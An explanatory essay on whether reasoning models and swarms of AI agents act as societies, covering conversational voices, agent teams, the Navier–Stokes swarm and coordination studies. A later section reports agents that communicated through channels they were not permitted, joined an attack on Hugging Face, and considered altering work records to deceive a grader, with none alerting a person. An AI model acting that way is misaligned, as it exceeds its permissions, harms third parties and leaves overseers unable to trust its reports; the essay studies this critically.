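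Features are patterns in a network's activity. Researchers find them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent the activity in one layer as a sum of a few patterns from a large set. One feature may appear mainly in text about finance, and another in expressions of frustration. Responding to finance does not make a feature an economist.

Voices are parts of the written reasoning that seem to come from different speakers. They do not correspond to the model's experts, because QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, writes in several voices but has no such experts.

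### Counting the voices

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, argue that these voices help explain why reasoning models do so well. They gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and four ordinary models. Two of the ordinary models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, share base models with DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B respectively, so a difference within either pair probably comes from later training, not size or design.

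Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, then read each piece of reasoning and counted four conversational behaviours: asking and answering a question, shifting to another perspective, conflict between perspectives ("Wait, that can't be right"), and reconciling those perspectives. Its counts agreed fairly well with a human rater's. Agreement was highest for conflict (0.86, where 1 is perfect) and lowest for questions and answers (0.63).

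Reasoning models write much more than ordinary ones, and any behaviour is more likely to appear in a longer text. Kim and colleagues therefore adjusted for the logarithm of length when they estimated how much more often reasoning models showed each behaviour than ordinary models did on the same problem. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, in the share of texts that showed a behaviour more than once.

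| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 compared with DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B compared with Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | +35 | +46 |
| Shift of perspective | +21 | +38 |
| Conflict of perspectives | not given in the main text | +29 |
| Reconciliation | +19 | +34 |

These differences are large, and length alone is unlikely to explain them. Unfortunately, the main text has no adjusted figure for conflict in DeepSeek-R1, since conflict is the behaviour most like a debate. The behaviours were also more common on harder problems.

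Kim and colleagues next used Gemini to count the perspectives in each text and describe their personalities and expertise. When DeepSeek-R1 rewrote the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", Gemini counted seven perspectives. One proposed new wordings, and another objected that "deep-seated" added an idea not in the original. But a human editor working alone also does both.

To check that Gemini could tell speakers apart, Kim and colleagues removed the names from transcripts of 1,196 public debates. Gemini's estimates of the number of speakers correlated with the true number at 0.86, and it assigned 82 per cent of the words correctly when there were two speakers and 69 per cent when there were four. This shows that Gemini can separate speakers when there are several. But every debate had at least two, so the test could not show whether Gemini would mistake the notes of one person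 who keeps changing her mind for the words of several speakers, which is the error a sceptic would worry about most.

### Making a model more conversational

Reasoning models might be more accurate and more conversational without one causing the other. To test this, Kim and colleagues looked for a feature they could strengthen. They used a smaller model with 8 billion parameters that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's output, and chose a feature that responds to words like "Oh!" when someone expresses surprise. About 66 per cent of the sampled passages in which it was active were conversations. At each token they added the feature's pattern $d$ to the activity $h$ in one layer:

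$$h' = h + s\,d$$

where $s$ is the strength of the change. The model then tried 1,024 arithmetic puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. (One answer is $(30 - 25 + 3) \times 4$.) With $s = 10$, accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, and all four conversational behaviours became more common. With $s = -10$, the behaviours became rarer and accuracy fell to 23.8 per cent.

It is not clear that dialogue caused the doubling. Strengthening the feature added about 1.1 conflicts between perspectives per text and raised accuracy by 28 points, while weakening it removed about 1.3 conflicts per text but lowered accuracy by only 3 points. If conflict accounted for most of the gain, reducing it should have lowered accuracy more. The model may also have improved simply by trying more combinations. In one puzzle that Kim and colleagues print, the unaltered model gives a short, wrong answer,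 while the altered one works through many failed attempts before finding that $(46 + 54) + (52 - 77) = 75$.

Kim and colleagues also tried 300 randomly chosen conversational features and 300 non-conversational ones. The conversational features improved accuracy by about 4 percentage points more than the non-conversational ones. This effect is much smaller than the doubling, but it is better evidence about conversation in general because the doubling came from one feature they had selected.

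A feature's label may describe little more than the words that activate it. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that 45 to 90 per cent of supposed reasoning features became active when they inserted a few associated tokens into text that contained no reasoning. The rise in accuracy still stands, but this finding is a reason for caution about calling the feature "conversational surprise" and then concluding that surprise in conversation improves reasoning.

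### Training that rewards only the answer

In another experiment, Kim and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small base model that had not been trained to follow instructions, on the same kind of puzzle. Correct answers earned 90 per cent of the reward and the right format earned 10 per cent, with no reward for dialogue. Over 250 rounds of training, accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58 per cent, and the model's reasoning more often included questions to itself and contradictions of its own statements. Shifts of perspective increased until about round 160 and then declined, while reconciliation hardly increased.

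By round 120 the model was writing sentences like "Maybe we can try using negative numbers". Kim and colleagues interpret the "we" as two simulated characters recognising that they are a group. This seems to read too much into the word, because mathematicians who work alone also write "we".

Evans and colleagues take results like this to mean that models rediscover the social nature of reasoning "through optimization pressure alone". But the base model had already learned from a huge amount of human writing, including people's arguments and corrections. The training shows that a conversational style is useful, or at least accompanies something useful, but not that a model would invent the style if it had never read a conversation.

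The best evidence that dialogue itself matters comes from an experiment in which, before the reward training, some models learned from dialogues between two to four characters and others from monologues that solved the same problems correctly. After 40 rounds, Qwen was right 38 per cent of the time if it had learned from dialogues and 28 per cent if it had learned from monologues. For Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, the figures were 40 and 18 per cent after 150 rounds. Dialogue sped up learning in both cases, but *a closer look at the societies of thought paper*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the two Qwen models eventually reached almost the same accuracy, while the gap between the Llama models remained.

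The samples also suggest that the two sets of examples differ in more than format, which the essay describes as the only difference. In the dialogue, the characters reach 20, notice that they need 32 and start again. The monologue goes straight to the answer and then checks it. Models trained on the dialogues may therefore have learned to recover from a failed attempt, which they could also have learned from a single voice. A fairer comparison would use monologues that contain the same mistakes and corrections.

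Evans and colleagues have since written that conversational structure "causally accounts for the models' accuracy advantage on hard reasoning tasks". This overstates the evidence, because in the original study's statistical model, social behaviours explained just over 20 per cent of the advantage, including their indirect effect through strategies such as checking and backtracking.

### Debate or checking?

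Other researchers do not seem to have repeated these experiments yet, but several 2026 studies examined whether words like "wait" and "but" do what they appear to do.

In *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026) stopped two small reasoning models from using any of about 30 words, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "we". The larger model's accuracy rose from 63.7 to 66.0 per cent on a broad set of reasoning tasks but fell from 91.2 to 89.5 per cent on school arithmetic. The smaller model's accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 15.1 to 10.1 per cent. Both models could still check and revise their work using different words. Yu and colleagues limited each answer to 4,096 tokens, so some of the gains may have come from finishing within that limit. Even so, the results suggest that checking does not depend on the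 words that make it sound like a conversation.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut models' reasoning short after each sentence and made them answer immediately. Confidence in the final answer usually rose suddenly, often over a single sentence. In one model this happened after 13 to 23 per cent of the reasoning, and in another after 43 to 68 per cent. Before that point, models often gave a different answer with some confidence and later changed it. Afterwards, they kept writing "wait" and proposing new checks, but the answer hardly ever changed.

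Scalena and colleagues confirmed the difference by altering a fifth of the numbers in the reasoning. The model kept its answer in 61 per cent of cases when the altered numbers came before the decisive point, and in 95 per cent when they came after it. So some of the apparent debate changes the result, and some takes place after the result is largely settled. Gemini's counts of conflict do not distinguish between the two.

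d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, examined more than a million pieces of reasoning for sudden changes of strategy. These were rare, did not become more common with training, and seldom improved accuracy. But when the researchers deliberately triggered a change at a moment when the model was uncertain, accuracy reliably improved. A second look therefore seems to help mainly when there is something to be unsure about. That is good advice for a committee, but it is equally good advice for one person.

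### Several voices and one reasoner

The LessWrong essay lists three explanations that fit all of Kim and colleagues' results. The model may repeat patterns of speech that it has learned are useful. It may contain internal representations of different reasoners that really exchange ideas. Or it may combine various hypotheses and strategies internally and produce text that just happens to resemble a conversation. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of such a discussion.

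Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, went much further in his newsletter Import AI (2026). He took the study, along with other findings, as evidence that language models "are becoming alive", in the sense that they have to represent other perspectives and minds to solve hard problems. But representing a mind is different from containing one. For example, a novelist can write a convincing quarrel between a judge and a thief while remaining one person.

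The voices also lack much of what makes a human group useful. On the ship's bridge, the bearing taker could see a landmark that the plotter could not. In a reasoning model, the same network writes every voice, and each voice has access to everything the others have written. If the network is wrong about some point of chemistry, the sceptical voice will probably be wrong about it too, just as copies of a single model share the same errors. The voices may still help by making the model try approaches it would otherwise have skipped, which is also how Hong and Page's random teams avoided getting stuck. But nobody has shown that the voice Gemini labels a chemistry expert knows more chemistry than the others.

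Minsky's objection to little people inside the head applies here too. If a model solves a problem because a chemist and a critic inside it have a discussion, we still need to explain how the chemist understands chemistry. An explanation based on components and features at least ends with parts that do not reason.

Kim and colleagues could reply that human thought may be no different. The psychologist George Herbert Mead and the literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin both saw thinking as an internalized conversation. If they were right, it would be unfair to hold a model's voices to a higher standard than our own. But someone who argues with herself about whether to change jobs is still one person, so the comparison is a reason to treat the model as one reasoner too.

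### One mind or many

Minsky used "agent" for a process seen from outside as a single thing, and "agency" for the arrangement of parts that produces the same behaviour. Whether a reasoning model is one thing or many similarly depends on what we are trying to explain. Someone deciding whether to trust its answer can treat it as a single system. An engineer who wants to know why it changed its answer halfway through may need to look at the voices, and one who wants to change how it writes may need to look at the features.

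This supports the subcomponent claim in one respect. Being made of parts can't disqualify a society from being intelligent, since brains are made of cells and a language model is made of simple calculations. But a society need not be a single mind just because a single mind can look like a society. Singh warned against taking Minsky's comparison too literally, because Minsky's agents are narrow specialists while people are general-purpose.

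The voices are also poor evidence for the claim because nobody can test one alone, as Sasaki and Pratt did with ants, and compare its performance with that of the whole. They have no aims apart from the task in the prompt, and none of them can leave. The boundary between two voices may depend entirely on how Gemini divides up the text, whereas two people are separate however anyone describes them, because one can be hungry, wrong or in pain while the other is not.

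## Teams and crowds of AI agents

AI agents that run separately are easier to count than the voices in one model's reasoning. An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a programming language, to carry out tasks with many steps. Each agent has its own record of what it has read and done. In September 2026, OpenAI had about 10,000 agents work together on a problem that had been open for roughly 90 years, and they solved it in 88 hours.

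The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which apply Newton's second law to fluids and help people design aircraft and forecast the weather. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The flow in the proof is a vortex that spirals inwards and becomes longer, thinner and faster, while its total energy stays finite. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) point out in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that most people who discuss the problem mean the version without an outside force, but the official prize problem includes both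 versions.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI's researchers divided the agents into groups whose members could message each other. They asked some groups to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. They also set some easier problems, and nearly 100 agents surprised them by solving one in about 50 hours, proving that a flow can break down under the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the internal friction of a fluid. OpenAI then moved agents from other famous problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution. Later the researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. The group that found the proof had received ideas this way.

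So people chose the problem, noticed which line of work was promising and moved the agents to it. Quanta Magazine describes the agents as autonomous but under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, which seems right. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the swarm had aims of its own.

The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens to solve Navier–Stokes. That is about 48,000 tokens, or 36,000 words, per message, so they did nearly all their writing outside the messages. If 10,000 agents shared the writing equally over 88 hours, each wrote about 41 tokens a second, and a single agent at that speed would have needed about a century to write it all.

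The swarm was therefore far faster than any of its members could have been. It is much harder to tell whether the agents achieved more by communicating than they would have by working separately at the same time. Suppose that an agent working alone for 88 hours has a probability $p$ of finding a proof. If $n$ agents work independently, the probability that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

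If each agent's chance $p$ of finding a correct proof is only 1 in 2,000, the chance that at least one of 10,000 independent agents finds one is 99.3 per cent. A computer can check the proofs, so the researchers could then have picked out the correct one, and the agents would have succeeded without communicating. In practice, copies of one model tend to fail in the same places, so 10,000 copies are less likely to succeed than 10,000 independent agents.

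OpenAI's account suggests that sharing ideas helped, because the successful group built on the Euler solution and on other groups' results. To measure how much it helped, OpenAI would have had to run a second set of agents with the same computing power but no way to communicate. OpenAI doesn't report such a test or an attempt by a single agent.

Scientific American reports that two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had meanwhile worked for about a year with language models, but without a swarm, on an approach that two other mathematicians had developed. Progress was slow until August 2026, when they proved that the Euler equations with an outside force can also break down. OpenAI began its own effort after hearing rumours that turned out to be related to their work, and has acknowledged that they proved that version first. A result of this kind evidently did not require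 a large swarm, although the swarm took only 50 hours, compared with their year of work.

### When a team beats a single agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled comparison of single agents and teams, which the Navier–Stokes run lacks. Single agents and teams had the same instructions, tools and total computing budget, so any difference in results should come from how the agents were organised. The study tested 260 combinations of model, task and organisation, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks.

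There were four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and someone combined their outputs at the end. Centralised teams had a coordinator that gave out work and checked it, while agents in decentralised teams exchanged messages as equals. Hybrid teams had both a coordinator and direct messages. The results depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Type of team | Change from a single agent's score |
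|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | Centralised | +80.8% |
| Web browsing | Decentralised | +9.2% |
| Planning in a game | All four types | −39% to −70.0% |

These are relative changes. If a single agent scored 40, a gain of 80.8 per cent would raise the score to about 72, and a loss of 70 per cent would cut it to 12.

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, since one can study a company's sales while another studies its debts. Planning is harder to divide because each step changes what is possible in the next. If one agent uses up the wood in step two, the others can't build with it in step three. A single agent can see the whole history, while the members of a team have to summarize what they know in messages that leave things out.

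The fixed budget also hurts teams. If five agents share 100,000 tokens and use a fifth of them on messages, each has only 16,000 left for its own work. Kim and colleagues think this is why teams did badly on tasks that required many different tools.

Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent already got more than about 45 per cent of a task right. The team then had less room to improve, but communicating took just as much effort. This is consistent with the Navier–Stokes result, because a single agent's chance of solving that problem was presumably far below 45 per cent.

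Mistakes spread most in independent teams, where they multiplied by a factor of 17.2 on the way to the final output, compared with 4.4 when a coordinator checked the work. Averaging and voting often cancel out separate errors when each agent answers the same short question, and Kim and colleagues note that voting helps teams on such tests. But when agents do different parts of a long job, there are no other answers to outvote a mistake such as a misread balance sheet.

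Kim and colleagues then tried to predict which organisation would work best from features of the task and the team. Their model explained only 37 per cent of the variation in performance, but it picked the best organisation for 87 per cent of the combinations they held back for testing. That sounds useful, but to judge it we would also need to know how often a simple rule, such as always choosing a single agent, would have been right.

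A user who wants the best answer and can afford it may reasonably choose a team of agents over a single one. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* cites a research system from Anthropic whose team of agents outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 by 90.2 per cent on the company's own test. But Anthropic has said that such systems use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Spending more through a team can therefore work, even though Kim and colleagues' results show that a team is often a poor way to spend a fixed amount.

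Both findings are getting old. Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025, and Kim and colleagues first posted their study that December, eight months before OpenAI began training the model that solved Navier–Stokes. In a newer experiment, Anthropic had a coordinated swarm and a group of independent agents search software for security flaws. The researchers told each independent agent where to search, while the agents in the swarm could concentrate on the most promising places. The swarm's agents also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. But an agent that missed a flaw did not spoil the others' work, and Anthropic found that coordination became much harder when agents depended on each other, as they do in large programming projects. The newer evidence is therefore consistent with the older study, at least on which tasks suit a team.

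### Testing for more than a collection

A team can score well even if its members hardly affect each other, so a high score does not show that they form an integrated whole. Christoph Riedl, who also led the 2021 analysis of the c factor in human groups, looked for direct evidence of integration in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025). He had agents play the guessing game that people played in Theiner's example, in which each player chooses a number and the group tries to make the total match a hidden target.

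Each group consisted of ten copies of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. They could not communicate and received no information about each other's guesses or the number of players. After each round, the only feedback was whether the total was too high or too low. As with the human players, agents that all react the same way keep overshooting in one direction and then the other, so they need different roles.

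Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules. In the second, each agent also received a persona with a name, occupation, personality and values. In the third, agents received the rules, personas and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

To look for integration, Riedl measured how well the agents' current guesses predicted what happened next. Mutual information, written $I$, is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. When two agents' guesses $X_1$ and $X_2$ help to predict a target $T$, one can divide the information into four parts:

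$$I(X_1, X_2;\, T) = U_1 + U_2 + R + S$$

$U_1$ is the information about the target that only the first agent provides, and $U_2$ is the information that only the second provides. The redundancy, $R$, is the information that either agent would provide alone. The synergy, $S$, is available only from both together. For example, if you toss two fair coins and the target is whether they match, seeing one coin doesn't help you predict the target but seeing both determines it, so there is one bit of synergy. If the second coin always copied the first and the target was how the first one landed, there would be one bit of redundancy instead.

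Riedl tried to predict the pair's next guesses. A second measure tested whether the group's total error predicted its own next value better than the individual guesses did, with their separate contributions added up. Riedl compared the results with those from shuffled versions of the same data. Shuffling breaks the links between particular agents or between the timing of their guesses.

Taken together, the groups in all three conditions showed more synergy than the shuffled data, but the evidence for any particular group was weak. On the second measure, only about 3.5 per cent of groups were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, fewer than expected by chance, so the positive result comes entirely from pooling hundreds of groups.

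Only groups whose agents were told to think about one another settled into a predictable pattern, in which three agents' guesses together helped to predict the group's next error. This was the clearest difference between the conditions. The agents in these groups also took on the most distinct roles. Riedl concluded that a prompt can turn a collection of agents into an integrated collective.

That claim goes rather far, since Riedl learned nothing from adding a third agent that the best pair had not already revealed. This suggests the agents were aligned with each other more than they were combined into something complex. Groups told to think about others also did not win significantly more often. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with both did better, which makes sense if members need a common goal as well as different roles.

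Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. A small one mostly kept swinging back and forth, and one reasoning model sometimes got stuck speculating about what the others would do. Riedl did not try to show that a group beats a single agent, and in this game it almost certainly would not. With the 50 possible targets in the human version, a single player who always guesses the middle of the remaining range needs at most six guesses. Riedl warns that synergy occurs in very simple systems and is not evidence of sophisticated thought or consciousness.

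### Collectives that nobody assigned

Twice in 2026, OpenAI's agents began working together although nobody had asked them to and they had no permitted way to communicate. In May and June, agents answering timed research questions shared answers and reported their progress in thousands of entries on a public wiki for German-speaking software developers. In July, about 1,200 agents in a test of cybersecurity skills built a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

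Tomer Simon, who works on security at Microsoft and used to study how people communicate in disasters, thinks "message board" is too weak a description. In *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), he argues that the agents formed social networks, much as people do when an earthquake cuts their telephone lines. In July, an agent that had taken over the founder's work directed hundreds of others, some of which passed work further down a chain. Agents developed conventions for replying, reserving shared resources and vetoing proposals. To get information for the rest, some ran experiments that were likely to end their own runs. But the arrangement was fragile. Agents sometimes overwrote each other's work, and the investigators warned that their partly automated analysis might overstate how coordinated the agents were.

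Many agents in the collective also stated, and acted on, the false belief that a grader would read the records of their work to check that they had solved their tasks legitimately. There was a grader, but it made no such check. At least a fifth of the agents showed interest in altering their records to deceive the grader.

Agreement strengthened this belief without adding any evidence. Suppose an observation is three times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false. If the odds start even, one such observation raises them to 3 to 1, and ten independent ones raise them to 59,049 to 1. But if one agent reads something in a document and nine others repeat it, the odds should stay at 3 to 1. Some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically, which let others check who sent a message but not whether it was true. Simon concludes that coordinating well, holding accurate beliefs and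 staying within authorised limits are separate matters, and that a collective can succeed at one while failing at the others.

The July collective comes closer to having its own aims than the Navier–Stokes swarm does. No person gave it its joint goal, which persisted after the founder's run ended. Its members were also free to refuse. Some left or objected, though this rarely changed the outcome. A few considered alerting a person, but none did.

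Still, the joint goal mostly served each agent's existing aim of passing its test. The agents also had similar instructions and probably similar training, and several invented the same conventions independently. Much of what looks like a group forming a purpose could therefore be many similar agents reaching the same conclusion. The experiments in which an agent sacrificed its own run are harder to explain this way, and are the best evidence that some agents put the group's success before their own.

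*The Mechanics of a Swarm* (Lütje, 2026) examines whether any of this helped the agents. Lütje used the wiki's public archive to reconstruct 907 cohorts, or sets of agents that seemed to be working on the same questions. Some cohorts started hours after others, so they could have used answers already shared. The first report of an answer came a median of 3.4 hours before a later cohort reached that question. But among the 510 cohorts whose progress Lütje could follow, those that coordinated more did not reliably get further.

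This is surprising, because sharing answers to identical questions should be the easiest way for a group to help its members. But the finding concerns how far agents said they got, not whether their answers were correct, and few agents can be shown to have received an answer in advance. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the true scores. Lütje also withdrew an earlier conclusion that newcomers had learned the wiki's conventions by reading older pages. Newcomers who adopted a particular marker had looked at pages containing it more often than those who did not (40 per cent compared with 32), but the difference could have other causes.

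Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, let researchers study a much larger crowd, with mixed results. Giordano De Marzo and David Garcia found many of the same statistical patterns there as in human online communities, such as a few posts getting most of the attention. David Holtz, who analysed the first three and a half days, found that more than nine in ten comments received no reply and about a third of messages were exact duplicates. Antikythera's *The Silicon Interior* describes a site shared by agents and people that went from a lively "proto-society" to mostly spam in just over a week.

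These findings are compatible, because a crowd can resemble a human community in its overall statistics even if its members don't converse much. Lütje mentions a model in which agents on the wiki only copy whatever is most visible, and this is enough to reproduce the way they crowded onto a few pages. For question three, whether interaction produces the group's intelligence, the lack of replies on Moltbook is therefore more informative than the statistical resemblance to human communities.

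### More speed or more intelligence

Some researchers expect collectives of agents to become the main form of advanced AI. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay for Google's DeepMind Institute, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. They support this by arguing that earlier leaps in intelligence were social. Two of the three also co-wrote a paper with Evans and colleagues that makes the same argument and calls the idea of a single, titanic mind "almost certainly wrong".

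According to a summary by the consultant Mark Neely, the essay attributes this collective intelligence to the rules, precedents and feedback that connect the agents, and holds that a well-organised set of models can often outperform a single, nominally smarter model. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) make a related argument about science. They expect deep breakthroughs to come from groups of agents that think in different ways, not from a single superintelligent agent.

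Ramez Naam (2026) is more sceptical, arguing in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that extra agents mainly provide speed. A thousand agents can solve a thousand separate problems much sooner than one can, but the gains from adding agents to a single hard problem shrink very quickly and may stop.

A simple model shows why. Suppose the quality of independent attempts at a problem follows a bell curve, and a group keeps only its best attempt. The table gives the expected quality of that attempt, in standard deviations above the average.

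| Number of attempts | Expected quality of the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 |

Going from 10,000 agents to a million adds only 1.01, less than going from one agent to ten does. If the agents are copies of one model and make similar attempts, the gains are smaller still.

The prospects improve if agents can build on each other's work. Suppose a group makes 1,000 attempts, starts the next 1,000 from the best of them, and does this for ten rounds. If every round adds as much as the first, the group's best attempt ends up 32.4 standard deviations above the starting average, compared with 3.85 if it makes all 10,000 attempts at once. That is far too optimistic for most problems, because later improvements are usually harder to find. But Henrich's craftsmen improve over generations in the same way, and building on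 earlier work is the best reply to Naam, who accepts that it is an open question whether many agents could produce conceptual breakthroughs. Someone or something must also recognise which attempt is worth building on, which is relatively easy when a computer can check a proof and much harder when the goal is a new theory in biology.

The Navier–Stokes swarm built on earlier results, but it also used a model that OpenAI calls significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, so we can't tell how much credit belongs to the number of agents. Smaller groups of agents have achieved a lot with strong models. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an unreleased Claude model had improved a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which are closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. Mathematicians had proved that about 42 per cent of these zeros lie on a certain line, and the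 model raised the proven share to more than 66 per cent. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that it coordinated about 60 other agents and wrote about 31 million tokens of mathematics, less than a four-thousandth of the Navier–Stokes total. The problems may differ greatly in difficulty, but the comparison somewhat supports Naam's view that the quality of the model matters more than the number of copies.

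Members of a large group can also make each other worse. In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026), the network scientist Petter Holme disputes the idea that agents will become brilliant together just because humanity has. Human societies also have mechanisms that make them collectively stupid, and the July agents' mistake about the grader suggests that AI agents can develop such mechanisms too.

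Present evidence suggests that Naam is right about agents that work separately on the same hard step. The DeepMind Institute's authors have a better case where work divides cleanly or each result makes the next one easier. Their prediction about general intelligence is less convincing. A single language model is already fairly general, so a society of agents would be general partly because its members were. In this respect, agents are much more like people in a company than neurons in a brain.

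### Model, agent or swarm

How capable an AI system is depends on what counts as the system. A model is the trained network, an agent is one run of a model with its own tools and memory, and a swarm is many agents working at once. Someone can credit the Navier–Stokes proof to any of the three, and each choice leads to different expectations. A customer who runs one agent on the same model for an afternoon should not expect a similar proof.

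Testing a single agent can cause the opposite mistake, which is to underestimate what many copies can do. If an agent has a 1 in 2,000 chance of completing a dangerous task, an evaluator who runs it 100 times has only a 5 per cent chance of seeing it succeed even once, and will probably report that the model lacks the ability. Someone who runs 10,000 independent copies has a 99.3 per cent chance of at least one success.

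Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) similarly argue in *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* that tests of AI systems working alone miss much of what will change the economy, because the large effects begin only when agents can coordinate well enough. Legg also co-wrote the definition of intelligence as success in a wide range of environments. That definition can apply to a model, an agent or a swarm, but each gets its own score.

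Some definitions of advanced AI already include groups of AI systems. *After AGI*, a commentary on a report by Google DeepMind researchers, notes that they define AGI at roughly the level of one person, and artificial superintelligence as a system "or a collective of systems" that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts in almost every field. A group of agents could therefore meet the definition of superintelligence even if no single agent in it did.

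It would help if developers reported the number of agents, the time and the computing budget with every result. Without such figures, readers cannot tell whether a better score came from a better model, a better way of organising agents or more spending. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an outside estimate that the Navier–Stokes run would have cost a customer between several million and about ten million dollars at list prices.

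Even counting agents is hard. The wiki's archive contains 3,103 user names, but Lütje estimates that only about 876 runs were behind them. During the Navier–Stokes effort, OpenAI moved its agents to a further-trained version of the model. Anyone who identifies an agent with its model would have to say that new agents took over the work, while anyone who identifies it with its memory and task could say that the same agents carried on with better abilities. Either way, the swarm continued, much as a ship's navigation routine survives a change of crew.

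Whatever best explains an ability is not necessarily what should be held responsible for it. Neely (2026), in *Agent networks*, argues that if a system's capability comes from how someone has connected its models, tools and permissions, accountability belongs with that arrangement too. He accepts the claim, from the essay he was responding to, that the quality of the work does not depend directly on whether a person or an AI fills a role, but he does not extend it to accountability. He wants each company to name one executive who answers for the whole system.

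This works well for the Navier–Stokes run, where OpenAI's researchers formed the groups, wrote the prompts and decided which ideas to share. It works less well for the July collective, because nobody designed the arrangement that carried out the attack. OpenAI said the agents took dangerous actions that no human had directed. Blaming individual agents would achieve little, since each run was temporary and many agents made only a small contribution. The collective had no assets and no continuing existence, so it could not compensate anyone. List argues that some companies are fit to be held responsible, but the collective had nothing like their ethics committees or legal representatives.

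OpenAI did have all of these. It also chose to run about 1,200 agents where they could find each other, and it was in the best position to change the model, the test and the monitoring afterwards. Its responsibility for the attack does not depend on whether those agents were one thing or many.
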